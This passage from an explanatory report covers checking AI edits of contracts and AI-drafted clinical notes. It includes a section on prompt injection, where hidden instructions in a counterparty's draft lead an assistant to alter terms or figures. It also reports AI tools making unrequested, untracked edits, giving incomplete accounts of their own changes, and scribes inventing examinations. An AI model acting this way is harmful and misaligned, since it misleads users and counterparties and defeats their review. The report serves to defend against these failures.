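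Other extraction methods would cause different errors. If the software kept the deletion and dropped the insertion, the model would receive "30 days" instead of "14 days". If it kept both without marking them, the model might receive "3014 days". The last error is plausible because all six Word extractors in one test joined neighbouring pieces of text without a space (Li, 2026, *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*).

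Zhao and colleagues examined 28 tracked revisions. Plain-text extraction lost the revised value entirely in 16 and supplied only the old value in another 3. Their own extraction software kept both values and marked the old one in 27 of the 28, while none of the other tools marked any old values.

This was a small part of a study mainly about coloured and highlighted text. The researchers also asked a model 12 questions that required it to choose between old and current values, and found almost no difference between their tool and one that simply discards deletions. Discarding a deletion often leaves the current text, so the simpler tool could get the right answer by luck. The researchers consider 12 questions too few to support a conclusion. The 28 revisions are better evidence that the problem exists than of how often it affects contracts.

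Li's results suggest that the problem extends beyond one tool. He tested ten widely used extraction programs and found eight kinds of visible Word content that at least one of them dropped. Tracked insertions are among the losses he describes, along with footnotes and text boxes, but he does not count them separately.

Using a better model may not help if the text is lost before it reaches the model. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examines 21 ways an Office file can show a person one thing and a model another. The same 16 affected three Claude models of different strengths, all of which received files through the same software. None of the 21 involves tracked changes, so this evidence is indirect, but a model would have the same difficulty with a tracked insertion it never received.

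The Word add-ins may avoid some of these losses. Anthropic states that Claude for Word reads the tracked changes and comments in the open document, and both it and Copilot can summarise them. For an AI summary of a redline, an add-in is probably a better choice than a general chatbot, but users should first check that it can report a known insertion and deletion. Even a perfect summary of the tracked changes would not reveal that the invoice condition is missing, because nobody tracked that change.

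### Hidden instructions in the other side's draft

A contract from the other side can also contain instructions that a person is unlikely to notice but an AI assistant may follow, a technique known as prompt injection. Anthropic warns that such instructions could be in a document's ordinary text, comments, tracked changes, headers or footers. In testing, it found situations in which they could make Claude for Word alter contract terms or financial figures.

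The resulting edit could look like the user's own work, because the assistant would be running in the user's copy of Word, under the user's account, and the user would then send the altered draft back. A careful reviewer could reject the edit if it appeared as a tracked change. Otherwise, the other side might receive a favourable term that the user appeared to have offered.

Anthropic advises people to use the add-in only with trusted documents, and gives counterparty files as an example of ones that may be unsafe. But it also promotes the add-in for reviewing counterparty redlines, which is hard to reconcile with that advice. The add-in asks for confirmation before operations it treats as risky, but this safeguard works only if the software detects the risk and the user reads the request. A firm can reduce the risk by giving the AI permission to comment on an incoming draft but not to edit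 it, and having a person make the changes.

### What careful lawyers do with a redline

In a well-run negotiation, each side keeps an untouched copy of every draft it sends and receives. When a draft comes back, the lawyer compares the whole document with the last version sent, rather than relying on the tracked changes the other side chose to show. Only this comparison would reveal the missing invoice condition in the second version of the example clause.

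AI editing makes the sender's own check more important too. Reyes may believe that the assistant changed only the payment period. If it also made untracked changes, a cover email stating that "all our changes are tracked" would be false, even though nobody meant to deceive. Before sending the draft, Reyes should compare it with the version the supplier received and mark any untracked changes.

Once the parties agree, someone normally accepts or rejects the remaining changes and prepares a clean copy for signature, without the revision history. The parties therefore need to keep the earlier drafts and the emails they were attached to, since these may later be the best evidence of what each side had agreed to.

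### If someone signs without noticing

US contract law generally binds people to what they sign, whether or not they read it, a rule lawyers call the duty to read. A customer who signs the version without the invoice condition therefore starts from a weak position, but courts make exceptions for fraud and some mistakes.

*Hand v. Dayton-Hudson*, a 1985 decision by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, closely resembles a concealed redline. Dayton-Hudson was dismissing John Hand, a staff lawyer, and offered him $38,000 to release all claims against it. Hand prepared a document that looked like the company's release but preserved claims for age discrimination and breach of contract. The company's representative signed without noticing the difference, and Hand later sued on those claims.

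Applying Michigan law, the court upheld a decision to reform the release, which means correcting the written document to match the deal it was supposed to record. The court held that Hand's deception, combined with the company's mistake about what it was signing, justified the correction even though the company had failed to catch the change.

An AI edit is harder to classify, because the sender may not know about it. If both sides had agreed on the invoice condition and the assistant dropped it without either noticing, the customer could ask for reformation on the ground of mutual mistake. Courts usually require clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil claims. The customer would need to show that the parties had agreed on the condition, for example with an earlier draft that both had approved.

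The case is stronger if the supplier discovers the error before signing and keeps quiet. In *Scion Breckenridge v. ASB Allegiance* (2013), where only one side had noticed a drafting error, the Delaware Supreme Court held that failing to read an agreement carefully does not by itself prevent a party from seeking reformation. An innocent AI edit can therefore become a basis for relief once the side that benefits knows about it and lets the other sign anyway.

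The customer's position is weaker if the parties had never agreed on the invoice condition, for example if it appeared in the customer's first draft but the clause was still under negotiation. A court then has no agreed term to restore, and the supplier can argue that the new wording was an offer the customer accepted. The customer might still be able to argue fraud if the supplier hid the change deliberately. If the change was accidental, the duty to read the contract is likely to count heavily against the customer.

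### What lawyers owe the other side

Lawyers also have professional duties that can apply before a contract dispute reaches court. The American Bar Association's Model Rules, on which most US states base their own, prohibit lawyers from knowingly making false statements of material fact to others and from conduct involving dishonesty or deceit. A lawyer who knowingly sends an incomplete redline and presents it as complete could break both rules.

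The State Bar of California concluded in Formal Opinion 2013-189 that a lawyer who makes a material change to a contract in a way that amounts to deceit or active concealment violates professional duties by failing to alert the other side. It also concluded that a lawyer who notices an opposing lawyer's apparent error, and did nothing to cause it, has no duty to point it out.

The American Bar Association took a stricter position on a narrower situation in Informal Opinion 86-1518. If a final draft accidentally omits a provision that both sides have agreed on, the lawyer who notices should tell the other side's lawyer. This fits the case of an AI dropping an invoice condition quite well, provided both sides had already agreed to that condition.

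For a lawyer who never notices the omission, the more relevant duty is competence. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association advised lawyers to check the output of generative AI to a degree that suits the tool and the task, but it didn't prescribe a method for contract edits. When a contract is about to go to the other side, it is hard to defend reading only the sentence the lawyer asked the AI to change.

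## Checking an AI edit against the original

A comparison program can check a whole edited document against the earlier version in seconds. It compares the two texts directly, so it finds untracked changes as easily as tracked ones.

### How the program finds differences

The program looks for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. It marks the remaining words in the old text as deletions and those in the new text as insertions. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026), a study of how AI models should write code edits, cites papers from 1976 and 1986 on this kind of comparison, which also underlies programmers' version control software.

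Let L(i, j) be the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i words of the old text and the first j words of the new one. It is zero if either text is empty. Otherwise:

```
L(i, j) = L(i-1, j-1) + 1             if old word i = new word j
L(i, j) = max( L(i-1, j), L(i, j-1) )   if they differ
```

The program fills in a table of these values, then works backwards from the last cell to recover the shared words. Commercial products use faster methods based on the same principle.

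In the payment clause from Dana Reyes's supply contract, the old text has 12 words and the new text has 9. They share 7 words in order, which leaves 5 deletions and 2 insertions:

```
The Customer shall pay within [deleted: 30] [inserted: 14] days of
[deleted: receiving a compliant invoice] [inserted: delivery].
```

Reyes's redline marked only the change from 30 to 14. The comparison also shows the lost invoice condition.

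*Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) uses a similar comparison to estimate how much work an AI rewrite creates for a reviewer. One measure is the share of the original that survives word for word, here 7 of 12 words, or 58%. Another is the number of separate changes the reviewer has to click through, so many small edits count as more work than a few large ones. That number includes insertions and replacements but not pure deletions, and leaving out deletions would be a mistake in contract review.

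The comparison also needs the version from before the AI made any changes. If Reyes compares the final draft with a copy the assistant has already tidied, the comparison won't show the tidying. Wu and Wu avoid this problem in their office-file tests by comparing each result with the exact file the AI received.

### Where comparison fails

A basic comparison matches only text that appears in the same order in both versions, so it doesn't show edits within moved text separately. Suppose an AI moves a liability clause from page 9 to page 14 and changes the cap from $500,000 to $50,000. The comparison shows the whole clause as deleted from page 9 and inserted on page 14, with no separate mark for the changed cap. Some products detect and label moves, but a reviewer who sees the label may not reread the clause.

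Wholesale rewording is a bigger problem with AI. When nearly every word is marked as changed, the reviewer has to read both versions in full, so the comparison saves little work. Research on program code suggests that models often change more than they need to. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) tested models on bugs whose smallest possible repair was already known. One version of GPT-5.5 repaired about 82% of the programs on its first attempt, but its unnecessary changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7. Opus also repaired programs reliably, so a good fix doesn't require a large edit.

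A scanned page is a picture, so software has to recognise the characters before it can compare the words. Its misreadings can appear as changes nobody made. Worse, they can hide a real change, for example if the original has a 3 and the software misreads a faint 8 in the edited version as a 3.

The program also can't compare text it doesn't extract. If it skips footnotes or text boxes, as several common extraction tools do, the comparison won't show edits there. In a spreadsheet, comparing displayed values wouldn't show that an assistant had wrongly replaced a formula with its current result.

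### Similarity scores and spot checks

Some software reports a comparison as a single percentage, which is useless as an alarm. Suppose a 60,000-character contract requires 30 days' notice and an AI edit makes it 60. Only one character has changed, so the versions are 99.998% identical (59,999 / 60,000). An alarm sensitive enough to catch this would also go off for a corrected comma, while one set at 99% would not go off until about 600 characters had changed.

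Scores that combine several checks can mislead in the same way. To test their checking software, Wu and Wu used 50 files in which the requested edit was correct but something unrelated had also changed. The files averaged 90 out of 100, but the software rejected all 50 under its all-or-nothing rule.

More sophisticated measures don't solve the problem either. In an appendix, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* tests whether generic measures could replace the study's specialised scoring programs. The researchers rescored 9,851 results using methods that included counts of changed characters, comparisons of numerical representations of meaning, and ratings from GPT 5.4.

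In the harder cases, where the edited document was within 20% of the original's length, no generic measure explained as much as 25% of the variance in the specialised scores. GPT 5.4 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.474, or about 22% of the variance (0.474²). Its correlation was 0.634, or about 40%, on the full sample, which includes documents that had obviously lost most of their text.

Character counts tended to penalise harmless rewording, while the model judges tended to give high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. The specialised programs are imperfect too, so some of the disagreement may come from their own errors. Still, a judge that overrates plausible text is a concern for anyone checking a contract.

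Reading a sample of clauses can easily miss a change that a full comparison would show. If an AI has altered one clause in 200 and a reviewer reads 20 at random, the chance of finding it is 10%. If it has altered two, the chance of finding at least one is 19%. For a 90% chance of finding a single altered clause, the reviewer would have to read 180 of the 200. Sampling is still a good way to estimate how often a tool makes mistakes across thousands of documents.

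### Checking numbers, negations and defined terms

When a redline is long, software can pick out the changes most likely to matter. For each clause, a program lists the numbers, dates, party names, negations and defined terms before and after the edit, and flags the clause if the lists differ. It would flag a change from 30 to 60 days even if a lot of harmless rewording surrounded it.

The program should treat "thirty (30) days" and "30 days" as the same, or it will produce too many false alarms. It should also compare clause by clause. If an AI swaps the fees in clauses 6 and 11, a list of all the numbers in the document will be unchanged. The program should count "unless", "except" and "without" as negations, as well as "not". It should also check capital letters, because "Affiliates" may have a contractual definition that "affiliates" does not.

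This check can miss changes that alter the deal. It would not catch the missing invoice condition unless "compliant invoice" was a defined term or someone had added the phrase to the list. It would also miss a change from "and" to "or", or from "best efforts" to "reasonable efforts". A firm can add these words to the list, but no list will cover everything. The check helps reviewers decide what to read first, but a clean result does not justify skipping the redline.

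Ordinary software is better suited than a language model to checking an edit against the original. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on manuscripts containing 145 verified errors. Reading the text alone, one model found about 1% of the numerical contradictions and the other 36%. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, and spotting a contradiction within a text is harder than comparing two versions. But a simple program will consistently find every changed number it can recognise.

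### Limiting where the AI can edit

Preventing unrequested changes is better than searching for them afterwards. The user can name the passages the AI may change, and ordinary software can reject any edit outside them. A stricter version uses targeted replacement, in which the model writes new text only for those passages.

*Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) tested the stricter version on configuration files, which contain settings for computer systems. The model proposed a new value for a setting, and a program inserted it in the right place. Every edit was correct and changed nothing else. When models rewrote whole files instead, Claude Sonnet made the edit faithfully 97.6% of the time, while a weaker model caused unrelated changes 97.6% of the time.

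The models did worst when they had to list their changes in the format that programmers' comparison tools use. Under strict rules for applying those lists, at most 2% of the edits succeeded. More tolerant software applied some of them incorrectly without warning. A model's description of its own changes therefore can't replace a comparison calculated by a program.

Configuration files have labelled settings, so this method is easier to use with them than it would be with contracts. A contract tool would have to identify the passage by clause number or exact wording. As with selecting a passage in Claude for Word, the limit wouldn't protect other wording inside the chosen clause.

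A strict limit can also leave the document inconsistent, for example if Reyes changes a defined term but not the clauses that rely on it. A sensible tool would list the other passages that seem to need changing and let Reyes approve them individually. That list might be incomplete, but the tool wouldn't make extra edits without permission.

### Asking a second model

A second AI model can review the first one's work. The evidence suggests it will find many errors, miss some important ones and raise a lot of false alarms.

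Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93, which is a good reason to use more than one. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. The test didn't measure false alarms, which would also add up with each added system.

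False alarms can be a serious problem. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested AI checkers on excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the planted citation errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are correct, was 55%. If both figures count errors in the same way, about 41% of its warnings were correct, so a lawyer would have investigated roughly three false alarms for every two real errors.

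The instructions given to the reviewer also matter. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, a prompt that emphasised verification raised the share of errors the models found from 12.1% to 22.2%, but they still missed more than three quarters.

Unlike Litvak's reviewers, someone checking an edit can give the model both versions. Comparing them makes it easy to find deletions that are invisible in the new text. But GPT 5.4's ratings in the DELEGATE-52 appendix show that having both versions isn't enough if the model only has to give a score. It is probably better to have a comparison program find every difference and then ask the model to explain how each one affects the deal. The model could still misjudge a change, but it couldn't omit one from the redline.

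### How well people catch errors

People also miss errors in fluent AI text. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the replies contained errors, and the physicians missed about two thirds of these on average, according to the summary in PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

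Human review worked better in other studies. *For the record*, a review of research on medical speech software, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports one fabrication in 50 AI drafts, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

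These studies involve different tasks and errors, so they don't give a general detection rate. An invented splint is easier to catch than a missing sentence. *For the record* notes that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognise that something is absent.

In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) argues that the only way to find an authority or fact missing from legal work is to redo the work. A reviewer can check a quotation or citation that is on the page, but nothing on the page points to an omission. Rules that require lawyers to certify their review don't solve this, since a certificate shows that a review took place but not that it was effective.

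That argument is strong for documents an AI drafts from scratch, but weaker for edits. The original contract still contains the invoice condition, so a comparison shows the omission as struck-through text. This is a good reason to give reviewers a redline rather than a clean copy. Summaries can also be checked against a source, although they leave out most of it on purpose. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a tool that flags omissions and unsupported claims for the person checking a summary of a witness's testimony.

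Showing reviewers evidence doesn't always make them more careful. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then revised their answers after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

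In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged whether the sources were supportive, so the study can't prove that the citations caused the change. Still, a contract reviewer should be wary of an AI's own explanation of its edits. A note such as "Shortened the payment period as requested" may be true and reassuring even if the AI also removed the invoice condition.

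Asking reviewers the right question before they judge an AI's draft can reduce overreliance on it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Doing both exercises may have been no better, or even worse.

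Participants still thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a firm shouldn't choose a review procedure just by asking staff which one they prefer. The experiment didn't involve contract edits, but the successful question is easy to adapt. Before reading a redline, a reviewer could ask what the AI assumed it was free to change.

### The cost of checking

Review can use up much of the time that AI saves. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional tasks, estimates how long experts take to do the work and to review an AI's attempt. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses these figures to calculate the possible savings. On average, an expert took 404 minutes to complete a task and 109 minutes to review a result, while GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft.

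If every draft were acceptable or needed only trivial corrections, the work would go 3.56 times as fast (404 / 113.5). But graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the expert's own work only 39% of the time. If the expert had to redo all the others from scratch, the work would go only 1.12 times as fast:

404 / (113.5 + 0.61 × 404) = 1.12

The true figure is somewhere in between. Even if an AI produced drafts instantly, the work would be at most about 3.7 times as fast unless review also got faster.

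These figures overstate the benefit of AI by assuming that reviewers catch every bad draft, but understate it by leaving out the time firms spend reviewing human work. The review times come from grading complete pieces of work, so checking a short redline should take much less time.

There is less time to save on small tasks. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that AI drafts saved clinicians at New York University about 20 seconds per reply. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 patient-physician conversations, which concluded that correcting AI drafts may take longer than writing the replies.

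Organisations may also be tempted to skip the check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of producing work with AI is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, which pushes organisations to use work that nobody has checked. The argument is theoretical, but it would readily apply to a law firm that charges a fixed fee for each contract, since the firm earns nothing extra for time spent checking.

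A lawyer reading 250 words a minute needs about 40 minutes to read a 60,000-character contract, which is about 10,000 words, but less than a minute to change its notice period by hand. If the lawyer has to reread the whole contract after AI makes that change, using AI loses time. If a comparison shows that only one number has changed, the check is quick, but AI still saves less than a minute. AI can save much more time when it restructures an entire agreement, but the redline will then mark most of the pages, and the lawyer will have to read nearly all of them.

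## Clinical notes: from AI draft to signed record

A lawyer can check an AI edit to a contract by comparing it with the earlier version. When an ambient scribe drafts a clinical note, the only source is a conversation, and the recording is usually deleted within weeks or months. After that, a reader can still find out who signed the note but may have no way to check a doubtful sentence against what was said.

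*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a telephone consultation about a rash, one of many run through commercial scribes. The clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The scribe's note still contained a physical examination section describing the rash. If a doctor signed that note, the next doctor would assume a colleague had seen the rash.

### From conversation to draft

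*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) divides an AI scribe's work into three stages. A microphone captures the conversation, speech-recognition software produces a transcript and tries to label the speakers, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft note. Each stage works only from the previous stage's output, so early mistakes carry forward.

The audio leaves out anything nobody says aloud, such as a swollen joint that the doctor sees but doesn't mention. The transcript may assign the right words to the wrong speaker, which can turn a doctor's question into a patient's symptom. The language model may then drop a detail or state a possible diagnosis as a definite one. In the rash consultation, the transcript showed that no examination had taken place, so the error arose at the language model stage.

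Healthcare organisations and scribe companies set their own retention rules. According to the Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*, UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days, while Microsoft stores them for up to 90 days in Dragon Copilot, a widely used scribe.

| Material | What usually happens to it | What it could show later |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | Disappears within weeks or months | What people said |
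| Transcript | Usually disappears with the audio | Roughly what people said |
| Unedited AI draft | Depends on the system | Which sentences the software wrote |
| Signed note | Stays in the chart for the period state law requires | What the clinician took responsibility for |
| Copies in later notes | Stay in those notes | How far an error spread |

A saved draft would show that the scribe wrote the examination section and the doctor left it in, but only the transcript or the audio would show that the examination never happened.

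### What an audit of three scribes found

Fox and colleagues put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes in June and August 2026 and collected 565 notes. None of the consultations involved a real patient; some came from research collections, and the researchers wrote the rest.

AI models searched each note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. For each of these, two models from different companies read the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject the error if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements. In the end, 618 errors were confirmed in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all the notes.

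The largest group of errors involved allergies and medication. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave half that dose. In another, about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

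Other notes recorded plans as already carried out, such as an ECG (a heart tracing) that the clinic had not yet booked. One clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately switched to a wrist brace, but two of the scribes recorded the thumb splint as treatment given.

Some of the errors might not occur in a clinic, because the scribes had no patient record and sometimes invented a name or sex for the patient. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with a confirmed error falls to 24.8%. The study also had no clinician-written notes from the same consultations, so it can't show whether scribes make more errors than clinicians.

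### Why published error rates are hard to compare

The researchers then tested how much the result depended on the reviewer. They applied four standards to 115 of the notes, with the same list of possible errors.

| Reviewer and instruction | Notes with at least one confirmed error |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, told to reject any error it could | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, given the same instruction | 54.8% |
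| Both models, with a third settling disagreements | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, told to keep anything worth correcting before the note enters the record | 96.5% |

The error rate for the same notes ranged from 28% to 97%. Nobody can say which figure is correct, because people reasonably disagree about what counts as an error. For example, a strict reviewer may ignore a fact under the wrong heading that a doctor about to sign might want to move.

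Two clinicians, one of them an author, checked samples of the results without knowing which errors the models had confirmed. They judged 32 of the 33 confirmed errors they saw to be genuine, but also all 13 of the rejected ones. That suggests the 31.3% figure is low by clinicians' standards. However, they accepted 45 of the 46 items, so they may have been inclined to agree with anything on the list.

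If one company reports errors in 10% of notes and another reports 35%, their products could be equally good, because their reviewers may define errors differently. Fox and colleagues cite a study by one vendor's research team in which the error rate for a single set of notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% once reviewers stopped counting reasonable clinical inferences as errors.

Error rates also depend on whether they are counted per sentence or per note. Another cited study found invented content in 1.47% of sentences. If a note has 30 sentences and errors are independent, about 36% of notes would contain at least one such sentence (1 − 0.9853^30), which is close to the finding of errors in a third of notes.

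NHS England tells organisations adopting an AI scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate, but Fox and colleagues found no standard for calculating one. A hospital comparing two scribes should run both on the same consultations and have the same reviewers count errors by the same written rules.

### What clinicians change before signing

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) examines a scribe in ordinary use. Thirty-one physicians at the University of California, Davis used it to draft 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. They rated 356 of the drafts for errors, usually on the day of the visit.

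In the pilot, physicians found omissions in 18% of the AI drafts and invented information in 11.5%. In 5.3%, they found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. The physicians had volunteered and were judging notes of their own visits, so other clinics might get different results.

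The scribe's vendor supplied editing figures for only 960 notes. The median physician edit changed 9% of the words, and averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Physicians left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Changing few words doesn't show that a physician was careless, since correcting a dangerous dose may take one word.

Suppose these rates hold at a clinic that produces 1,000 notes. Physicians would sign about 150 of them unedited. If drafts with invented content are as likely as any others to go unedited, about 17 of those 150 would contain some (150 × 0.115).

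That independence assumption probably makes the figure of 17 too high, because a physician who notices invented content will usually remove it. The assumption is more realistic for a physician who signs without reading. The figure also excludes errors that survive in edited notes. About 98 of the other 850 drafts would initially contain invented content, and a physician might correct the treatment plan but miss an invented symptom.

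When clinicians edit AI drafts, they mostly change facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a program to compare 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine, with their AI drafts, and grouped the changes into 713 edits. Of these, 40% involved tests, procedures and other orders, 30.3% involved symptoms and 27.3% involved medication. Only 7.2% replaced everyday words with medical terms or the reverse. The study was possible because the hospital still had the AI drafts. It included only edited notes and didn't count the errors that clinicians left in.

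The same group interviewed 30 clinicians for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026). Some had corrected drafts that gave the patient a spouse's medical history. In one case, a nurse came in to discuss another patient's chemotherapy, and the AI scribe put the discussion in the note. Clinicians also softened diagnoses that the scribe had stated too firmly.

Clinicians also added details to justify a bill, and one had learned, for legal protection, to write "low suspicion for lupus" rather than that the patient didn't have it. So a signed note can differ from the conversation for good reasons.

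### How much a signature can guarantee

The Federation of State Medical Boards holds US physicians fully responsible for the notes they sign, however they produced them, and discourages automatic signatures, according to TMLT's *Using AI Medical Scribes*. British regulators rely even more on the clinician. Fox and colleagues report that a scribe that summarises consultations is not a medical device in Great Britain as long as a clinician reviews its summaries.

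Neither the audit nor the Davis pilot measured how many errors clinicians catch. In the simulation with AI-drafted patient messages, physicians missed about two thirds of the errors, which is a reason to worry. Clinicians reviewing notes of their own consultations have an advantage because they were there, but that advantage fades if they wait until evening to sign the day's notes.

Software can help with some of this checking while the transcript still exists. In tests that Fox and colleagues describe, AI reviewers were fairly good at recognising notes with added or altered content, but not much better than chance at recognising those with omissions. The best method caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean ones. Clinicians therefore still have to look for omissions themselves.

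Ontario's experience shows how easily a buyer of AI scribes can leave accuracy to the doctor who signs the note. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), by the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, examined how the province had approved 20 scribe vendors. Each vendor had submitted notes based on the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals had found inaccuracies in the notes from all 20.

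Nine scribes invented information, including referrals and blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

Accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points and had no minimum score, so a vendor could score zero on it and still reach the 371 points it needed. The evaluators also didn't watch vendors produce their notes, so vendors could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result.

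Ontario's procurement minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors happened in testing, not in medical appointments (Canadian HR Reporter, *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*). Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the test involved 2024-era scribes and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. These points are fair, and two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate. But the province approved these products after seeing the errors and didn't require the software to make doctors confirm that they had checked each note.

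The auditor recommended adding that confirmation, and the procurement agency, Supply Ontario, agreed to study whether it was feasible. The agency also agreed to set minimum scores in future but refused to give accuracy more weight. Like a lawyer's certificate of review, a confirmation wouldn't show how carefully the doctor had checked.

### Comparisons with human notes

Clinicians make mistakes in their own notes too. In a vendor-written study that Fox and colleagues cite, reviewers found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes from the same visits.

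UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) summarises a larger comparison run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits, and 30 people rated the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher in every case. For a patient with back pain, the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, according to Federal Practitioner, and gaps were wider when the recording had background noise or the speaker wore a mask.

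The clinicians in that study were not seeing patients at the same time, so their notes may have been better than usual. A small outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, used notes from real appointments and got the opposite result. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6, across only 18 pairs. Both studies used versions of the same rating scale. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two people using that scale to rate the same notes barely agreed.

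*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison of AI and human scribes across 710 emergency visits. The quality of the notes was similar for adult patients, but the AI's notes were worse for children. Physicians wrote more of the note themselves when they used the AI.

The strongest argument for scribes is the work they save. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review that found consistent reductions in documentation burden and mental effort. Kuhn reports that the largest study across several health systems found modest average time savings but no reduction in the time clinicians spent on records after hours. Some clinicians may have saved time by checking less, which these averages can't show.

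### The dispute over keeping recordings

According to IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog summary of a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, US hospitals often delete transcripts as soon as the clinician finalises the note, mainly because they fear malpractice claims. Deletion prevents researchers from checking how accurate the notes were.

Misrai and colleagues want hospitals to keep transcripts so that independent reviewers can compare the care patients received with clinical guidelines. Under their proposal, hospitals would delete the audio after a short period, for example once the clinician has checked the transcript, and remove identifying details from the transcripts. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* adds that a transcript preserves a patient's own account, which a doctor's summary may play down.

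The same article acknowledges that stolen recordings could expose very private conversations, and that a lawyer could use any difference between the transcript and the note against the doctor, even if the doctor had corrected the scribe. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* points out that patients also talk about relatives and friends, who never agreed to a recording.

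The case for a short retention period is strong, but ending it at signature would be too early, because a patient may not see the invented examination until they read the note at home. Keeping the unedited draft for longer seems easier to justify than keeping the audio, since the draft contains much less of the conversation and still shows what the software wrote.

US law doesn't clearly settle whether patients can see this material. Federal privacy rules give patients access to a "designated record set", which includes their medical and billing records and anything else used to make decisions about them. McDermott's *All About AI Scribes* advises that whether a recording or transcript belongs to this set depends on how the clinic uses it. Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News* notes that hospitals must also classify prompts and confidence scores. A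 contract with a scribe company should therefore specify deletion periods that fit the hospital's own legal duties, as Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026) recommends.

One of the first court rulings on patient access to AI scribe recordings went against the patient. Gail Raphael asked a Washington state court for the scribe's recording of a video visit in which her doctor withdrew from her care. In *Raphael v. Mantei*, the trial judge ruled on 7 August that the clinic used the recording for an "administrative purpose", which exempts it from the state's patient access law (Henry, *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*).

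Medical associations had supported the clinic, arguing that a recording is a temporary aid like dictation or handwritten notes and contains no professional judgement. That reasonably describes how doctors use recordings, but handwritten notes already reflect the doctor's choices, whereas a recording is independent evidence of what both people said. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it interpreted a patient-access law rather than the rules for obtaining evidence in a lawsuit.

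In *Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare*, a proposed class action filed in San Diego in November 2025, a patient alleges that a clinic recorded his visit without his consent. He also alleges that the scribe falsely wrote in his chart that he knew about the recording and agreed to it.

### What audit logs record

The audit trail in an electronic health record system, usually called an audit log, records the user account and time of each action in a patient's chart. Many systems also store earlier versions of notes, which show the wording that changed.

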